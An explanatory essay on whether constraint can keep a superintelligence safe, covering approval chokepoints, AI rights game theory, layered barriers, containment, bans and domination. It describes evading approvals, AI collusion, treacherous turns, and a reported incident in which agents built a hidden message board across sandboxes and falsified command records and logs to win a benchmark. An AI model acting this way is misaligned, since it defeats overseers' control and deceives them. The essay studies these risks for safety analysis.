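I is the system's intelligence, K is its relevant knowledge and C is its control, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers what a system achieves by working things out, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it achieves through authority alone. Luuk includes the third because rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state.

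Suppose I is 1, K is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The impact is then 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.1, or 0.26. Halving the system's intelligence (I) reduces the impact only to 0.22, while halving its control (C) reduces it to 0.13, because C appears in every term. Luuk offers the formula as a way to keep the three factors apart, not as a measured law. The formula also treats control as something the system has or lacks at a given moment. If a more intelligent system could gain more control by persuading people or hacking, C would rise with I and be much harder to limit.

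### Ten required approvals

Luuk's simulations of discovery also tested institutional limits. Some discoveries become available only after others, and in some runs ten of the possible discoveries are chokepoints, which take longer to test because the simulated researcher, or agent, has to wait for authorisation. Luuk placed them at the steps on which the most later discoveries depended. A chokepoint took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. He ran each combination 100 times, with these average times to finish:

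| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, chokepoints make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the ordinary agent. The superintelligent agent leaves the chokepoints until last, and then can do little but wait.

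But the system loses less time in absolute terms than the ordinary agent, 41 units compared with nearly 56, and still finishes almost three times sooner. The extra 41 units give people more time to respond before the system finishes, but the chokepoints don't slow it enough for the ordinary agent to finish first.

The simulation also assumes that the chokepoints hold. It models them only as longer waits, which Luuk describes as delays "that no amount of intelligence can bypass". The agent can't forge an approval or deceive the person who gives it, and nobody refuses permission. The simulation therefore shows what approvals would do if they worked on a superintelligence, but it doesn't test whether they would work, which is the main point in dispute.

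Suppose the superintelligent agent could avoid 90% of its extra waiting time while the ordinary agent still had to wait. By a rough calculation, it would finish in about 15 units instead of 51.5 in the digital setting. It would then be roughly ten times as fast as the ordinary agent, so the chokepoints would slightly increase its advantage.

Luuk accepts that safety based on control is futile if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority and a superintelligence will find it. But he argues that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a route to that authority. The superintelligence would have to find a flaw, have the access needed to exploit it, and act before people responded, all of which depend on how people designed the particular system. He recommends dividing authority so that no single conversation can unlock anything critical, and confirming approvals through separate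 channels or special hardware.

These are sensible precautions, and they would make persuasion harder for the same reason that requiring three guards to agree does. However, Luuk notes that businesses want agents with broad permissions and have an incentive to weaken approvals that slow them down. Owners might therefore drop an approval rule themselves, without a superintelligence having to defeat it.

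### Hanson's retirement country

Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) for trusting shared institutions more than shared values. He describes a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. He says they would look for friends, low prices and protection from theft rather than consult a survey of citizens' values.

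Hanson expects the same to apply to robots. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be capable and law-abiding, since both sides can then gain from trade. Later, people will have few skills to sell and will live off their property, like pensioners. Hanson thinks this income could let them live comfortably in a very rich world, as long as the robots respect property rights and settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

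In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares this with David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors will keep certain good values. He thinks it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts.

A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* asks why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law wouldn't give them other good values too. The objection shows that "law-abiding" can mean two things. If the robots obey because their makers built them to respect the law, Hanson's proposal is a form of alignment with a narrower target. That target might be easier to hit, since lawyers have already written much of it down, but the robots' good behaviour would still depend on what they want. If they obey because someone would punish them otherwise, the proposal needs an enforcer that can punish a superintelligence.

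Retired people also have a protection that Hanson's comparison leaves out. Younger citizens have a personal reason to keep pensions safe because they expect to grow old, whereas robots would not expect to become human.

### A game between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for laws that would give even a misaligned AI system a reason to keep the peace. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and treat humans and AI systems as two players. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it, since either would stop it from pursuing its goal. An AI attack is any attempt to stop humans from pursuing theirs. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI system's:

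| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI system | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI system expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better to attack in both cases. Humans face the same payoffs, so they attack too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each.

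Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into this position. AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to the companies that make them. A company would rather have a system that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has good reason to delete the second and run the first. If the second system resisted, the government would probably help the company, which would give the system a reason to disempower the government as well.

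They reject two possible remedies:

- Legal duties for AI systems, with punishments for breaking them, would add little deterrence, because a misaligned system already expects its owner to switch it off.
- A right not to be switched off arbitrarily would help the system only at the humans' expense. As *Beyond Control* puts the worry, humans might discard such a costly promise and attack first. Peace would also depend on the exact payoffs.

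One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as companies can. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would remain to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce billions of small contracts, such as one that paid a system in computing time for a cancer cure. Both sides would gain from each trade, and they would lose the gains from future trades if they went to war.

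Suppose a year of trade is worth 500 to each side and each later year counts for 10% less than the one before. Trade is then worth 5,000 in total, which raises each side's payoff from peace from 3,000 to 8,000. An AI system that expects peace does best by keeping it, since attacking still yields only 5,000. But a system that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. With these invented figures, trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but doesn't create that expectation. Salib and Goldstein think law can help create it by giving everyone the same rules to coordinate around.

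### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein apply their model to "moderate-power" systems, whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin. They set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. In the example above, peace yields 8,000 only because humans have something to sell and attacking brings losses. If a system could win easily and then supply itself with everything it had been buying, attacking might yield more than 8,000.

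They argue that some superintelligent systems would still fall in the moderate group because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system earns £1 million an hour from research and could clean an office ten times as fast as a person. It would still do better to pay a person £20 an hour to clean, because it would lose £1 million in research income for each hour it spent cleaning.

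This argument is valid, but it assumes that both sides keep what they own. Comparative advantage explains why the system would hire a cleaner instead of doing the work itself, but it doesn't show that the system would do better by hiring people than by taking their land and building machines to do the cleaning. It also doesn't guarantee that human wages will cover the cost of food. When engines became cheap, farmers kept far fewer horses instead of keeping them all on lower rations.

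Salib and Goldstein's proposal also conflicts with another reason for optimism. Grace imagines a future where AI systems own nothing, earn nothing, can't vote and face general suspicion, and these disadvantages stop them from gaining much power. Property rights would remove some of these disadvantages. A system with money could legally buy computers, hire people and pay for political campaigns. Rights might make AI systems less inclined to attack now but more likely to succeed if they attack later, so it matters a great deal how much richer and more capable they become in the meantime.

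### Enforcers who can be beaten or bought

A law binds a powerful party only if judges can find out what happened and police can enforce their judgment. A party that can overpower the police, deceive the judges or choose their replacements is bound only by its own willingness to obey. Two conquests show how a small group can take over a much larger society by capturing the institutions that govern it.

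In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca in Peru with 168 men and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. The empire had millions of subjects, but its officials were used to obeying the emperor, so the Spaniards could use its chain of command by giving orders through their prisoner. After killing him, they installed new emperors whom they hoped to control.

The East India Company, a British trading corporation, took over Bengal more gradually. Its army defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II and his allies, and in 1765 he granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company used the revenue to pay an army of mostly Indian soldiers. The emperor kept his title, so someone who read only the formal documents might have thought the Company worked for him.

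This case is awkward for Grace's argument because a corporation did seize power over millions of people. The British Parliament later restricted the Company and ended its rule in India in 1858. It could do so because the British state, unlike the rulers of Bengal, was stronger than the Company.

Neither case shows that such a takeover is likely. Many small expeditions failed and are less famous as a result. Pizarro also benefited from an epidemic, a recent civil war and thousands of local allies. But the conquests show that a small group can take control of a large society whose institutions are working. They also make it less reassuring that a superintelligence would begin without its own army or government.

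Strong parties sometimes accept rules that constrain them. In 1995, the United States joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO), whose judges could rule against any member. When the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs in November 2003, the European Union threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within a month.

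The WTO had no police to enforce its rules. The United States complied partly because other countries could hurt it, and it had joined the WTO because the rules also restrained its trading partners. Later American governments decided that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new members. By December 2019, too few remained to hear new appeals.

The rules worked for years without a stronger enforcer, but they stopped working well once the strongest member no longer thought they served its interests. Gulliver's sworn articles similarly kept him in Lilliput only until the court decided to blind him. A superintelligence might accept human law while it needed factories, electricity or cooperation that only people could provide. People would have to preserve this dependence, even though the system would have strong reasons to end it and its customers might willingly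 help.

### Would AI systems check one another?

If people were too weak to enforce the law, other AI systems might do it for them. Another reader of *Prefer Law to Values* thinks this might work if there were many competing AI systems, just as rival elites have sometimes stopped each other from cheating everyone else. If a single system dominated, there would be no rivals to stop it.

*The case for AI property rights* suggests why rivals might protect humans too. If humans and AI systems held property under the same law, a system that helped take human property would set a precedent that others could use against it. The essay imagines AI systems reasoning that "first they came for the humans", adapting Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for other people.

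This gives the systems a real reason for caution, but they could avoid setting a precedent that threatens them by drawing a clear line between humans and themselves. Human societies have often drawn such lines. In the nineteenth century, the United States took vast areas of land from Native Americans while its courts continued to protect settlers' property, and the settlers didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken next.

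Rivals can also restrain one another without protecting anyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting each other. They invited no African rulers. Several superintelligent systems could make a similar bargain about the Earth's resources, and a balance of power among them would make the bargain more stable.

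Whether AI systems would collude depends a good deal on how different they are. Suppose each system that learns of a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it to people. If 100 systems decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they are 100 copies of one model that all make the same decision, the chance is 95%. Salib and Goldstein note that copies that share goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. They also think the first system to reach human level might discourage investment in others, which would leave few independent rivals.

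The attack on Hugging Face gave a little evidence on both sides, since many of OpenAI's agents worked together but a few refused to join. Nobody had offered those few a reward for refusing, and they had no property to protect. Developers could try to make such refusals more common by using systems from different companies as monitors and rewarding reports that turn out to be true. Rewards would help less if the systems could privately offer each other something better.

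### What existing law binds

Existing rules on advanced AI apply to its developers. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, including by fining companies that break them. Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord of September 29, 2026, also apply to companies, though the accord is voluntary. Courts cannot fine an AI system, because under current law AI systems own nothing and have no legal duties.

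Salib and Goldstein expect rules of this kind to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. A fine gives a company a reason to control its system, but not the ability to do so. If the system had copied itself onto other people's computers, its maker might be as helpless as the regulator. They think the law will eventually need to impose duties on AI systems directly. They also think the systems must have property rights first, because a system with something to lose has a reason to avoid punishment.

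For now, governments can enforce rules for developers. A company has offices, bank accounts, data centres that are hard to hide, and directors who can be sent to prison. A law can require it to install approvals that don't depend on the system's cooperation, let inspectors test them, and delay a stronger model until they work. Proposals to ban superintelligence also depend on governments' ability to enforce rules, which lasts only while the party that has to obey is still a company.

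## What part should constraint play in safety?

Nobody has shown that constraint would reliably control a superintelligence. Some people conclude that constraint can only support other safety methods, others that it must come before them, and others that nobody should build one at all.

### Holding on until alignment is ready

Nick Bostrom treats capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure. He argues that unless people plan to confine a superintelligence forever, they will eventually have to give it acceptable goals. Until then, barriers can limit the damage from mistakes and give researchers time to study the system.

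How much the barriers help depends on how long alignment research takes. Suppose the barriers have a 5% chance of failing each year. If researchers solve alignment in three years, the barriers have about an 86% chance of holding until then. If it takes twenty years, the chance falls to about 36%.

Someone also has to decide when the temporary period is over, and much of the evidence will be how the system behaves behind the barriers. A system with bad goals could behave well until it got out, just as it could until training ended, and then turn against people, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. This is a serious problem for his position, because people would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read the system's goals from its internal computations. A company losing money while it waits may also decide too early that it has enough evidence.

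### What a second and third barrier add

Developers who don't fully trust any one barrier will use several. Suppose a laboratory has a sandbox, a program that flags suspicious actions and a person who must approve any outside connection, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But if a single ability lets the AI defeat all three, they will fail together nearly one time in ten, and the laboratory gains almost nothing from the extra barriers.

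Real barriers are probably somewhere in between. Let s be the chance that the system has an ability that defeats everything, and r the chance that a barrier fails if the system lacks that ability. The chance that n barriers all fail is:

P = s + (1 − s) × rⁿ

In the table, r is set so that each barrier on its own still fails one time in ten:

| Chance that one ability defeats everything | One barrier fails | Three barriers all fail | Four barriers all fail |
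|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth barrier makes the laboratory ten times safer in the top row and hardly helps in the others. To find out which row it is in, the laboratory has to test the barriers together, against the same attacker. It can't find out by testing each barrier separately, because the second column is the same in every row.

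Independence is a reasonable assumption for many accidents. A fire door and a sprinkler rarely break on the same day, because nobody chooses when they break. A capable adversary can wait until it can defeat every barrier, and it can look for something they share, such as an administrator with authority over all three or an operating system that runs both the sandbox and the monitor. Getting past one barrier is also evidence that it can get past the rest. In the 5% row, once one barrier has failed, the chance that the system can defeat every barrier rises from 5% to 50%.

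The attack on Hugging Face included a failure of this kind. According to *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman 2026), the agents built a message board inside an internal package repository, a store of software. This shared service let them reach one another despite the walls between their sandboxes. Gulliver's strings had a similar weakness, because if he was strong enough to break one quickly, he might have been strong enough to break them all.

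Layered barriers work better when each takes a different ability to defeat. Finding software flaws won't help a system get past a missing network cable, and persuasiveness won't help it against a guard who never reads its messages. But a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything, so it might have all the necessary abilities. Layers are therefore most useful against systems that are strong in some areas and weak in others.

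### Containment before alignment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, thinks containment has to come first. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X in January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He described alignment without enforceable limits as "asking nicely". By containment he means being able to set boundaries on a system and restrict its agency, which covers most kinds of constraint.

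Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, argues that a system able to keep improving itself would need both containment and alignment "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met in the relevant professions has a reassuring answer to how this could be done.

"Asking nicely" is an unfair description of alignment, because training changes the system itself and doesn't depend on its agreement. But developers can't be sure what training has produced until they see the system act, and they will want to be able to stop it if they were wrong. In this sense, Suleyman is right to put containment before alignment.

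But he sets a condition that nobody knows how to meet for a superintelligence. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), the interviewer suggested to him that his book seemed to argue for containment while also calling it, to some extent, impossible.

Suleyman's alternative is "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI says it is working on. These systems tend to specialise in one field and have limited autonomy. His main example is a medical system that he says scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% at most for doctors. A system like this should be easier to contain, because it can read test results without being able to spend money or run code on other people's computers. But it is too specialised to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

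Suleyman has also said that Microsoft won't continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*). If Microsoft keeps to this and nobody learns how to contain a general superintelligence, putting containment first will mean Microsoft never builds one. Its rivals still might, and Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

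### Alignment as the lasting answer

Other researchers think that developers who need strong containment have already made their main mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a non-adversarial principle, under which people should never build a system that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. Every improvement in a system's intelligence helps it search for a way out if it is looking for one, but helps its makers if it shares their goals. Alignment could therefore keep working at levels of ability where no barrier would hold.

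This is a strong argument against relying on a box forever, but a box can still be useful. Developers may wrongly believe they have aligned a system, and an attempt to get past a barrier would reveal their mistake, provided the barrier held. A system can also cross a boundary without trying to escape, as OpenAI's agents did while looking for test answers.

Another objection is that one developer's success doesn't protect anyone from the others. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation" because other people can build systems without the same restrictions. Militaries may not accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some criminals will want one that provides it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an existing open-source model to give far more help with pandemic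 agents.

Nielsen also argues that alignment work brings superintelligence closer. One alignment technique, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become an enormously successful product, which helped start the current AI race. He thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

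Constraining a system protects people only from that system. If the main danger is that somebody else will build an unsafe one, making one's own system safer won't be enough, whether by constraint or any other method. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, concentrates on the technical side of alignment but also says that other parts of the problem are crucially important.

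### Not building it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, so governments should stop everyone from trying.

To do this, Aguirre proposes that governments measure and cap the computation that goes into AI systems. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them. He thinks governments could enforce the rules through the supply chain, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

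Aguirre wants "Tool AI" instead of superintelligence. Tool AI can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties. He doesn't rule out building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and has the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement is not binding, and no government had enacted a ban by early October 2026.

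Legislators had begun to propose bans, however. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled one in the United States. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would:

- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who broke the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
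- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models
- have the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence
- make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies support it. The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general and seemed unaware of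 its technical meaning.

Defining superintelligence is also a problem for supporters of a ban. Under the American bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, and it might cover models that companies already sell. A higher standard would let developers come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law.

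A successful ban would also have a large downside. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance on a scale impossible without one. If constraint or alignment would have worked, much of the harm from never trying would fall on people who died of diseases that could have been cured.

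The most common objection is that some developers would ignore the ban, so it would stop only the careful ones. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2, includes an earlier post that puts the chance of a pause on the way to AGI at about two in three. One online commenter put it at 1%. Wood replies that both China and the United States have made powerful companies obey controls, and that small groups probably couldn't get enough computing power to reach AGI first. His reply is persuasive for now, but it would weaken if better methods let people train the same system with far less computation.

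A ban doesn't remove the need for constraint either. The agency in the American bill would have to detect dangerous capabilities during permitted research and contain them while removing them. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the agency could supervise its destruction only while people were still able to destroy it.

### Trusting a barrier too much

Barriers can make people less safe by encouraging them to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Suppose the laboratory with three barriers assumes that they fail independently and estimates a 0.1% chance of containment failure per dangerous experiment. It runs 20 experiments, when it might have run none without the barriers, and accepts about a 2% chance of at least one failure. If the true chance is 5% per experiment, the chance of at least one failure is about 64%.

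The mistake here is the estimate, and removing the barriers wouldn't make any experiment safer. But such estimates are easy to get wrong, and a laboratory that wants to run an experiment has a motive to accept a low one. People with no stake in the result should therefore set the estimate, and they should also ask whether they would run the experiment if the barriers were as bad as the evidence allows.

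Developers can have false confidence in a system's values as well as in its constraints. A developer who wrongly believes that a system shares human values may give it far more access than one who wrongly believes that a sandbox is secure.

### Prisoners with a grievance

Constraint might also turn a system that would have cooperated into an adversary. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a threat to shut a system down can give it a reason to attack first. A system trained on human writing might also imitate the many prisoners in that writing who resent their jailers.

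Suleyman worries about this too, but he blames developers who lead a system to believe it might have rights. He asks readers to imagine that the Hugging Face agents had also believed people were imprisoning them unfairly. He told CNBC that an AI that thinks it has rights would be "much, much harder" to turn off, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

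His example also suggests that AI agents don't need a grievance to deceive people. The agents falsified their command records and edited logs in pursuit of a benchmark score. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist modification doesn't depend on resentment either. Constraint therefore probably creates little extra hostility in a system whose goals already conflict with ours. It is more likely to create hostility in a system that cares how people treat it and would otherwise have helped them.

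Developers can reduce that risk without releasing the system. They could explain the reasons for the limits, keep the promises they make to the system and relax the limits as evidence of its good conduct accumulates. These steps would do little if the system could easily tell that the promises were false, so developers would have to make them sincerely.

### Does confinement wrong the system?

Confining an AI system might harm it if the system is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compares parts of the constitution to a manifesto for the AI welfare movement.

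Suleyman argues that AI systems aren't conscious, that consciousness probably requires a living body, and that Claude's expressions of uncertainty are worthless as evidence because Anthropic trained it to make them. The last point is good, but it applies equally to a system trained to deny being conscious. Developers would need evidence other than what they trained the system to say.

Suleyman says he would change his mind if such evidence appeared. According to Business Today's *Stop AI development if…*, if consciousness started to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until developers could design the consciousness out. This would avoid the moral problem only if developers could recognise consciousness when it emerged, and he accepts that the science isn't settled.

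Moral standing wouldn't automatically make constraint wrong. A person with a dangerous infection has done nothing to deserve isolation, but health authorities may still impose it to protect others. They should keep it as short and comfortable as they can. Similarly, the overseers of a system that might be conscious could regularly review the limits placed on it and store a copy instead of deleting it.

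Concern for a system's welfare needn't rule out control in practice. When Anthropic retired its Claude Opus 3 model, the company interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog because the model said it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Yet Claude's constitution gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut Claude down.

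### Who holds the leash

Even if all these problems were solved and a superintelligence did exactly what its operator said, it would be as dangerous as the operator's orders. Nielsen describes an "AI control fallacy" that "confuses having control over ASI [artificial superintelligence] with being safe from ASI".

Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Some leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Nielsen quotes a historian's claim that police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would give similar groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

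Someone who controls a powerful AI needn't be a cultist to be dangerous. Wood's "Oligarch Control Problem" concerns the few people who would control systems close to AGI. He thinks they could be ordinary people who put their own security first because they feared that a rival would attack or replace them. By the time everyone else wanted to restrain them, it might be too late.

This is a powerful objection to some forms of constraint, but not all. A leash lets its holder direct the system's abilities, so a tighter leash gives the holder more power, whereas a narrow box limits what anybody can get from the system. A drug company whose oracle can only answer yes or no about the company's own molecules doesn't gain the means to take over a country. But a company or government with a superintelligence would have strong reasons to widen the box for itself, so somebody else would have to be able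 to keep it narrow.

Nielsen suggests that people working on safety should ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere in society. He generally favours the second, though he admits he doesn't know of a complete solution. His question helps in choosing between safeguards. For example, an outside inspector who can stop a company's system spreads control more widely, unlike a better monitoring tool that only the company can use.

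### Freedom under a kind master

If a superintelligence had excellent values, people might see no further need to constrain it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they would still lose their freedom. He uses the republican theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates them. To dominate someone is to have the capacity to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, whether or not one ever does. Applied to a superintelligence, the argument goes roughly like this:

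1. Power over people is arbitrary unless something forces it to take account of their interests as they see them.
2. In a free society, citizens can challenge their government's decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it.
3. People couldn't challenge or overthrow a superintelligence that they were unable to check.
4. It would therefore dominate them, however kindly it behaved.

Sparrow compares people in this position to the pets of kind owners, who may roam the house freely but only as long as the owner allows it. He expects that people would try to please the machine in case it turned against them, much as an employee learns to anticipate the moods of a boss with too much power.

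Sparrow argues that even if an aligned superintelligence never wanted to interfere with people, they would still depend on its wishes, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He allows that they might remain free if its design made such a wish impossible, but he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence this way. He also warns that fixed motives would be dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests differed from their own.

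Someone might also accept domination in return for an end to disease and poverty. Sparrow thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular, but doesn't rule out every such bargain. People dying of a curable disease might reasonably value the cure more than republican freedom. This is a reason to accept a loss of freedom, but it doesn't show that there would be no loss.

Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to want constraint however good a system's values are, because a real ability to refuse or stop the system would make its power less arbitrary. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence, so he concludes that people should consider halting the research. Even if limits did work, a company that controlled the system and answered to nobody could interfere in people's lives just as arbitrarily, so Sparrow's test would require the public to be able to check the company too.
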